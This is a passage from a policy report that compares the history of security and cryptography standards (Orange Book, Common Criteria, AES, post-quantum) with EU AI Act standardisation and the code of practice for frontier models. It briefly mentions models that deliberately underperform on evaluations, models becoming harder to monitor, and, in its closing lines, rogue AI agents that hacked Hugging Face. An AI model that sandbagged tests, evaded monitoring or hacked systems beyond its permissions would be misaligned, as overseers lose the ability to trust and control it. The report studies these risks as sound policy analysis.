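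Controlled trials have failed to establish whether some treatments work. In the 1960s psychiatrists tried LSD as an aid to psychotherapy, and Oram argues in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* that their difficulty in showing whether it worked did as much to end the research as the controversy over recreational use. Patients could easily tell whether they had taken LSD or a placebo, and the result depended on the therapist and the setting as well as the drug. Frontier models are hard to test for a similar reason, because their behaviour also varies with the user and the setting. But they are easier to test than any drug in one respect, since every copy of a model's weights is identical and a researcher can run the same test thousands of times without endangering a patient.

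Drug regulators also have the advantage that a compound does not change, so the evidence for a drug first sold in 1970 still applies today. A company selling a generic copy can usually rely on the original trials if it shows that its version delivers the same ingredient to the bloodstream at about the same rate. Developers replace frontier models within months, and researchers have no comparable test of how much of the evidence about one model applies to the next.

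## Cybersecurity: product criteria, encryption and a voluntary framework

Computer security specialists have been writing standards for fast-changing products for more than 40 years, with mixed results. The US Defense Department took about four years to write criteria for secure computers, but few companies built the most secure kinds. To choose an encryption standard, NIST invited anyone to try to break the candidates. The process took just under five years, and the winner now protects phones, bank transfers and much else. NIST also wrote a framework for managing cyber risk in one year, largely because it let each organisation decide how much security was enough.

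### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s, computers that several people could use at once created a security problem for the American armed forces. The Air Force's transport command wanted to process secrets on a machine that people without security clearance also used. A Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware concluded that nobody could make such a system secure with the technology of the time. Its report was available to officials from 1970. In 1972 an Air Force panel proposed a small central program that would check every request for information. The program would have to resist tampering and be simple enough for experts to analyse completely.

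The department at first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies were selling anyway, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* by Lipner (2015), who reviewed the criteria before publication. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, outlined a scheme in 1979. The Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover, on 15 August that year. It reissued the criteria with some revisions in 1985, according to Chokhani (1992).

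That makes about four years from outline to publication. The start date is debatable, because the centre that published the book received its charter only in October 1982, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations*. The book came out ten months after the charter, but a public draft had already appeared in May 1982. Counting from the 1972 panel gives eleven years.

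The Orange Book sorted products into classes, with D for those that didn't meet the requirements for any higher class. The last column shows the number of evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, based on Lipner's figures. Some products were evaluated more than once.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of users' actions, and clearing of deleted data | 32 |
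| B1 | Labels such as "secret", which users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A structured design, with a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | A formal mathematical specification of the design | 4 |

Government teams carried out the evaluations, and they soon disagreed with vendors about what the criteria meant. The group that wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary. Evaluators had to decide, for instance, whether a "named object" included the channels that programs use to pass messages to each other. A 1988 entry on a forum shared by evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". An early draft of the criteria had listed real systems as examples of each class, but the group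 removed the list. IBM's RACF had been the suggested example for C2, yet in 1984 evaluators put it in C1, apparently because it did not clear deleted data before reusing the space.

Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little documentation at those levels. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which, according to Lipner, satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers who built the products.

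Few companies volunteered for evaluation. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The government had completed only 30 evaluations by the end of 1992, but it completed 17 in 1994 alone. The requirement evidently created demand, though later than planned.

The Orange Book did not create demand for its higher security classes. It assumed that vendors would start at C2 and work their way up, because ordinary businesses would also want labels that users could not override. Businesses did not want them, and in a Navy experiment with secure email, a system built on such labels was almost unusable. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of customers. Individual logins and activity records did become normal features of operating systems, but Lipner leaves open whether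 vendors would have added them anyway.

The classes were also written for standalone computers, as Schaefer, who helped develop them, acknowledges in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* By the 1990s most office computers were on networks, but the C2 rating that Windows NT 3.5 received in 1995 covered a machine with no network connection.

### The Common Criteria and the trouble with certificates

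Only American vendors could use the US scheme, so other countries created their own. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria in 1990 and revised them in 1991. Evaluators gave one rating for a product's security features and another for their confidence in those features, whereas the Orange Book had combined the two in one class. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic now had to pay for two evaluations. In 1993 European and North American governments began to merge their schemes. They published the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996, and it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in 1999.

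Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a "security target" that lists a product's security features and the threats they should withstand. A laboratory then checks the product against that document at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. At level 1, the evaluators mainly test whether the features work as described. At level 4, they also study the detailed design and some of the source code, and search for weaknesses. Level 7 requires formal mathematical methods in the design. A higher level indicates a more thorough evaluation, not better security features.

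In the 2000s a level 4 evaluation commonly took one to two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the vendor's own staff. Software companies released new versions at about the same pace. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its C2 rating under the old American scheme in December 1999, about two months before Microsoft launched Windows 2000. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate under the Common Criteria in October 2002, a year after the launch of Windows XP.

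The Windows 2000 certificate also shows how much a certificate's meaning depends on the security target. The target followed a government profile for organisations whose users were not hostile and where attempts to break in would be casual or accidental. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and XP. The certificate was accurate, but many buyers would have assumed that it covered such attacks. A certificate also applies only to one exact version and set-up, so an administrator who installs a later security patch may be safer but is, strictly speaking, no longer running the certified product.

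In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing large numbers of flaws in commercial software. Lipner reports that evaluated products withstood attack no better than unevaluated ones, and that the countries in the scheme eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. In 2014 they agreed to limit the certificates they would accept from one another. To be accepted, a certificate now generally has to be at level 2 or below, or follow a shared profile that specifies tests for one type of product, such as a firewall.

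By 1999 the Common Criteria had written procedures and a growing number of competent laboratories, and the international scheme assumed that laboratories in different countries would reach much the same results. Someone who cares mostly about those marks could call the standard mature by then, 16 years after the Orange Book. But on Lipner's evidence, nobody had shown a link between the standard and safety in use, so it had not matured by all four marks.

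### Encryption and the test of public attack

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American standard of 1977 used short keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours by trying possible keys. NIST had already announced in January 1997 that it would look for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

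NIST invited anyone to submit a design, on condition that all of it was public and free to use. It accepted 15 candidates in August 1998 and asked cryptographers to attack them. The cryptographers found a serious weakness in one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the list to five a year later, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published the standard on 26 November 2001, and the standard took effect for federal agencies six months later.

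A laboratory can easily check whether a product runs AES correctly by comparing its output with published examples, because every correct program produces the same output from the same key and message. Security is harder to test because nobody knows how to prove that such a cipher is unbreakable, so cryptographers measure how close they can get to breaking it. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten with the shortest key. When NIST chose AES, the best attacks on that version worked against only six or seven rounds and were far too slow to use. The remaining rounds were a safety margin that anyone could try to reduce by finding a better attack.

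The evidence for AES's security comes from experts who looked for the worst case, had every detail of the design, and could make their reputations by finding a flaw. A tester might instead count an AI model's trials without a failure, but thirty thousand random messages would reveal almost nothing about AES, since an attacker would not choose messages at random. A complete attack is also easy to confirm. *Some notes about anthropics new results*, a July 2026 post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack's author can send over the code, and anyone can run it to see whether it recovers the key. The post warns that a modest speed-up to an impractical attack is much harder to check.

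Cryptographers had done most of the work on AES before NIST published it as a standard. It met all four marks of maturity more or less on publication, and NIST has since made only editorial changes.

### A candidate that failed late

AES uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. Two computers that have never communicated need a way to agree on that key and to check each other's digital signatures. They have mostly used RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography for this, but a large quantum computer could break both. In December 2016 NIST formally called for "post-quantum" replacements. It accepted 69 candidates and spent more than five years eliminating most of them.

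One candidate was SIKE, which had the advantage of small keys and used a method cryptographers had known since 2011. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic. On 5 July 2022 NIST chose four other designs to standardise and kept SIKE for further study. Twenty-five days later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, posted an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The attack used a theorem from 1997 that specialists had not thought to apply.

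This was arguably a success, because the competition exposed SIKE before anyone had to rely on it. In the web trial, the companies had combined SIKE with an established method, so an attacker would have needed to break both. But SIKE had survived eleven years of public study and several rounds of a competition designed to find such flaws. That is good evidence of security, but a new attack can make such evidence worthless within hours.

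NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a process lasting seven years and eight months. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The competition for additional signature methods continues, and AI models now help find attacks on the candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened one of them, HAWK. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also sped up an attack on a seven-round version of AES, but the full ten-round version remains secure in practice.

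### The findings of November and December 2026

Two further sets of AI findings became public within a week of each other, and many people confused them. One concerns the new post-quantum standards and the other older cryptography in use today.

Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems whose running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had thought possible. But the algorithm is far too slow to be useful at the sizes used in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum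 operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks would be faster, but they are also far beyond practical reach.

The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards also happen to avoid the design that helps the attack most, which increases security by enlarging each algebraic block of the lattice. They keep the blocks the same size and add more of them. The group still expects researchers to improve the attack, and recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice systems.

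On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed a second set of findings, about "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum standards, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed a faster move the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

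On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the two sets of findings were unrelated (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

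Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in cryptographers' strict sense of the word. No one has publicly confirmed this. If it is true, the flaw went unnoticed for more than 25 years after NIST adopted the curve.

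A mature standard can therefore become a weaker guide to safety without any change in its text. Laboratories can still check products against it and get the same results as before, and there are as many competent assessors as there were in November. A regulator who relied on certificates would have no way to notice the change.

The response has been quick for standards work. In October Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published NIST's plan for the changeover, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. The plan would disallow the vulnerable public-key methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Just over five weeks later, on 3 December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition, and Soghoian reports that it promised a tighter timetable soon. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to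 move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

Engineers can move quickly because the replacement already exists. NIST began the post-quantum competition ten years ago in case someone built a large quantum computer, and about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network already uses ML-KEM. ML-KEM is usually paired with an older algorithm, so an attacker has to break both. Within a week, AI research gave cryptographers reason to re-examine the mathematics behind ML-KEM, and possibly behind the older algorithm as well.

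The secrecy around the December findings also weakens the test that made AES trustworthy. The companies are withholding their methods because criminals and foreign governments could use them. Until they publish them, independent cryptographers cannot confirm how serious the flaws are or look for related ones. They have to rely on what officials and the two companies tell them, much as outsiders have to rely on a developer's own report of its tests for biological weapons.

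### A framework in one year

On 12 February 2013 President Barack Obama signed an order requiring NIST to produce a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, within a year. NIST asked the public for ideas, held five workshops around the country, and published a preliminary version in October. It published the first full version on the deadline, 12 February 2014.

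NIST could work so fast because it mostly organised what security teams already did. The framework groups their work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It divides these into 98 desired outcomes and, for each, cites existing standards that explain how to achieve it. One outcome is that an organisation makes backups and tests them periodically, but the framework does not specify how often. A hospital might back up its records every hour and a small water company every month, and both could reasonably say they use the framework.

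An organisation describes its current security and the security it wants, then plans how to close the gap. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", but NIST did not intend the tiers as grades and set no minimum. The document was easy to agree on because nobody had to decide how much security a power company needs and no company could fail.

The framework was voluntary until 11 May 2017, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use it and report on how they were managing their risks. The order made a method of planning compulsory but did not set a minimum level of security. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses that follow the framework, or one of several similar standards, a legal defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

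Even without such a law, a court might consider a voluntary standard when deciding whether a company was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about NIST's AI framework, citing a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owners at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could apply similar reasoning to a developer that ignored well-known safety advice, though a judge would have difficulty applying a framework that does not define what is good enough.

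It is also hard to tell how much the cybersecurity framework has improved security. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found that the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had not measured the framework's effects across their sectors. The framework is not a mature standard by the four marks, because it contains no test that others could repeat. NIST has revised it twice, most recently in February 2024, but has never tried to turn it into a mature standard.

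| | Time to first standard | Time to binding use | Time to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product criteria | 1979 to August 1983: about 4 years | 4 years to the 1987 policy; 9 to its 1992 deadline | Not reached (16 years if the Common Criteria count) |
| AES | January 1997 to November 2001: just under 5 years | 6 months | On publication |
| Post-quantum standards | December 2016 to August 2024: 7 years 8 months | August 2024 to January 2027: about 2½ years | Arguably on publication |
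| Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 to February 2014: 1 year | 3 years 3 months | Not reached; it sets no test |

The January 2027 date is an NSA deadline for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Most other federal systems have more time. A June 2026 executive order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important ones and 2035 for the rest.

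### Which of these AI testing resembles

Evaluating a frontier model before release most resembles evaluation under the Orange Book and the Common Criteria. In each case, an outside body examines a complicated commercial product that its maker will soon replace. The maker controls much of the evidence, and the evaluators need a shared understanding of vague terms. Like the Common Criteria levels, the AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade how thorough the examination was. If the comparison holds, a law could produce a published standard and a supply of evaluators within several years but still leave it unclear whether certified models were safer.

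Lipner calls the Orange Book a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better cybersecurity. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about outside checks. They want AI developers to document their safety decisions thoroughly, and they point to aviation software, where such records let regulators audit a manufacturer's work. The two histories can be reconciled because aviation's documents guide the people who build the software, while many computer vendors wrote theirs only for the evaluators.

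AI red teams may find encryption the better comparison because, like cryptographers, they search for the worst case, and a working software exploit is as easy to confirm as a recovered key. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement makes a similar connection, describing repeated attempts to break a system as the way cryptography earns trust. But an encryption algorithm fits in a short public document and stays the same for decades, while most frontier developers keep their models' weights secret. Attackers also regularly find ways around a model's safeguards. NIST could discard any candidate algorithm with a serious weakness and still have others to choose from, but a regulator that applied the same rule to frontier models might have none left to approve.

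The cybersecurity framework is the closest match for the rules AI companies have today. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has a similar structure, with four functions instead of five, and also lets organisations decide how much risk to accept. Supporters of flexible regulation can fairly point out that NIST wrote the cybersecurity framework in a year and that a president from the other party later made it binding. That speed is much less encouraging for someone who wants the government to block dangerous models, because NIST achieved it by not deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator with the power to block models would have to decide that.

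## The European Union: committee standards and a code of practice

Since 2023, a committee of standards experts has been drafting harmonised standards for the "high-risk AI systems" covered by the EU's AI Act. It published the first in July 2026, more than a year late. A group of independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, in just over nine months.

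The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and frontier models. It treats a system as high-risk because of its use, for example to rank job applicants, run part of a power grid or assist the police, and a fairly simple program can qualify. The rules for frontier models apply because of the models' general abilities, whatever people use them for. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, both sets of rules matter, but testing against a standard for hiring tools would not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The committee's delays are therefore good evidence of how long Europe takes to write AI standards, but only indirect evidence of how long it would take to standardise tests of frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing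 its researchers keep up to date.

### From a request to a harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The request covered ten topics: risk management, data quality, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and the procedure for assessing whether a system complies.

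A draft passes through several stages before it has any legal effect. National standards bodies appoint experts, who write the draft in a working group. The committee can hold an internal ballot to bring out objections early, and the working group then reviews the comments. Anyone can then comment through a national body during a public enquiry. The working group revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on it. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only from then.

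JTC 21 could not simply adopt an existing international standard. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission, which prefers to build on international standards, decided that this one did not match the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. In 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers in the committee.

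CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in the work in September 2024. The following February, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

After the April 2025 deadline passed, the Commission replaced its request with one that reflected the final text of the Act. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the two bodies until 31 August, ten weeks later, and they missed that date too. Two drafts had gone to internal ballots in June and drew many comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reported that experts were still working through the comments and that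 final adoption was likely in 2026.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it.

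Skipping the vote saves months, but it also delays the correction of flaws found during the enquiry. Normally, these may be corrected before publication. Under the October measures, the committee deals with comments about them in the next edition, which CEN and CENELEC promised to start immediately after publishing the first. In the meantime, companies could rely on the first edition, including any such flaws, as proof of compliance, provided the Commission had cited it.

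An obvious objection to the shortcuts is that they weaken the stages at which consumer groups, trade unions and small firms have the most influence. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The consumer body, ANEC, had experts in every working group of JTC 21, and the trade union body, ETUC, had prepared detailed comments on the June drafts. Such organisations could still comment on the six late drafts, but only after a small group had written them. The European Commission acknowledges that they already struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. In response to the general concern, CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the four organisations, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary.

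Even before the shortcuts, some critics thought the process was too closed. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission answered that more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities, according to a questionnaire the committee had sent to its members. But it said the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, so an outsider cannot check the figure. The Commission opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies and the committee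 needs their engineers' knowledge. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, but its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The shortcuts seem to have saved time. The draft quality management standard entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, when CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) forecast publication at the end of January 2027. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, more than six months earlier than forecast. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

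EN 18286 covers one of the ten topics. It is a management standard and contains no method for measuring whether a hiring tool is accurate or fair. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it announces that the standard "changes everything".

In late October the other standards the Commission had requested were still in development. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. JTC 21 had also published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but the Commission has not cited it. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the committee looks certain to miss its latest target for at least some of the drafts.

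### New dates for the high-risk rules

Without a harmonised standard, a company has to work out for itself what a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy" requires. The maker of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards in full. If no such standards exist, it has to pay an outside body to assess it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules for two years. On 19 November the Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus. The package would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that the support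 was ready, or on a fixed final date if the support was not ready by then.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the final dates and dropped the link. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

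| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If duties begin only when standards are ready, companies with experts on the committee benefit from slow work, because it postpones their duties. A fixed date removes that incentive and lets companies plan, but legislators have now moved a fixed date once, so companies may reasonably expect them to move it again.

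The regulation gives the late standards as one of several reasons for the change. Some governments had also been slow to name the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and the system for approving outside assessors was behind schedule. Completing the standards by August 2025 might therefore not have been enough to keep the original dates.

Supporters of the delay could point out that companies would otherwise have paid lawyers and consultants to guess at requirements that a standard might soon settle differently. But the delay hurts the people these systems judge. If a maker lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The sixteen-month delay therefore means that more systems may never have to comply.

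The new timetable is also tight. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to renew it if drafts are unfinished by then. Its guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

### Why the standards were late

In January 2023, four months before the Commission sent its request, Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in the online law and security publication Lawfare that the AI Act would rely on standards that did not exist. Researchers lacked dependable ways to show that an AI system was robust or free of unfair bias, so a committee would have little settled practice to write down. It might write vague standards that left the hard decisions to companies, or strict ones that many AI systems could not meet.

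The warning has proved largely accurate on timing. On 2 August 2026, when the main high-risk rules were originally due to apply, one standard existed and the Commission had cited none. Pouget's concern about content is harder to judge, because the committee finished a management standard first and has not yet published the standards on accuracy, robustness and bias.

People close to the work have other explanations, although most accept that the science is part of it. One is the size of the task, since the standards have to suit products as different as exam-marking software and medical scanners. Another is that the committee began drafting while legislators were still changing the Act. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about European AI standards, also blames the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start.

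Another explanation is the need for consensus. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Experts from more than 20 countries take part. The committee's secretariat told EU governments in a presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), that including so many views was crucial to the quality of the standards but took time.

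The secretariat added that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. The committee does not pay them a salary, so they depend on their employers or work in their own time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports that JTC 21 published a health and safety paper in March 2025 with advice on managing stress from heavy workloads. One EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards of all kinds, an average of less than €8,000 each.

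The scientific explanation is close to Pouget's. Smith writes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". This is a serious obstacle because the Commission, in its request, defines the state of the art as what rests on consolidated findings and is accepted as good practice, and asks for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria where they apply. A committee can hardly write such a standard if researchers disagree about how to measure the property it covers.

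Other European standards show that procedure can cause long delays even when there is no scientific problem to solve. Smith notes that the revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade. The Commission postponed legal cybersecurity duties for radio equipment, such as wireless toys and smart watches, by a year to August 2025 because the standards were late.

The order in which the AI standards are appearing suggests that unsettled science also contributes to the delay. The standard on quality management, where the committee could draw on decades of practice in other industries, came first, while the one on evaluating computer vision is still in draft. But the logging standard is also in draft, and logging is familiar to any software engineer, so procedure and inexperience probably account for much of the delay so far. The unsettled science is likely to matter more for the standards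 on accuracy and robustness. More staff and faster votes would help with procedure and inexperience, but not much with the science.

### A code of practice in nine months

The duties for general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2025, too soon for a harmonised standard. The Act therefore required the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, to organise a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Work began on 30 September 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They published three drafts for comment and delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

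The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the groups that dealt with safety and security. More than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties contributed. The chairs read the comments and decided what to write, so the contributors, unlike the members of JTC 21, did not have to reach a consensus. The chairs also met the model developers in separate workshops, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave the developers privileged access.

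The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. About two dozen companies had signed by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

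A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether the companies that signed were following the code.

### What the code asks of an evaluation

Signatories must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the developer evaluates the model, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with limits it set in its own safety framework. It reports its findings to the AI Office when it releases the model, but does not have to wait for approval.

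Under the code, these evaluations should be scientifically rigorous, with results that are reproducible and carry over from the test to real conditions. Testers should elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse it, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. These demands resemble two marks of a mature standard, repeatable results and a link to safety in use, but developers must work out how to meet them. The code lists kinds of evaluation, such as question sets, red teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people with a task, but does not specify the questions, the scoring or a pass mark.

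The code of practice and the Commission's request to JTC 21 both use the phrase "state of the art", but in almost opposite senses. Signatories to the code promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. The Commission's request uses the phrase for findings that are already consolidated and methods that people already accept. If experts disagree about how to test for a risk, a committee working from the Commission's definition has no accepted method to put in a standard, whereas the code's chairs could tell developers to use the best methods available.

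This allows the code to keep up with research, but it makes compliance harder to judge. Suppose one developer tests for biological risk with a laboratory design task like Anthropic's RNA test, and another uses a long multiple-choice exam in virology. The first is probably closer to the forefront, but the code specifies neither test, and both developers could say in good faith that they had complied. The AI Office would have to decide whether the exam was good enough. Its decision would depend on which methods experts considered best at the time, and that might change before the case ended.

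The code also asks for independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it makes the requirement weakest for the risks that few outsiders have the expertise to assess, which may be where an outside check is most useful.

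Even the parts of the code that deal with management need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. The code names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission published a legal analysis of what this commitment means, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The analysis draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the four responsibilities into a detailed checklist. The code's short, flexible text was quick to agree on, but some of the detailed work that a standards committee would have done before publication is now happening afterwards.

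### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warned that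 such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur. She cited a case in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

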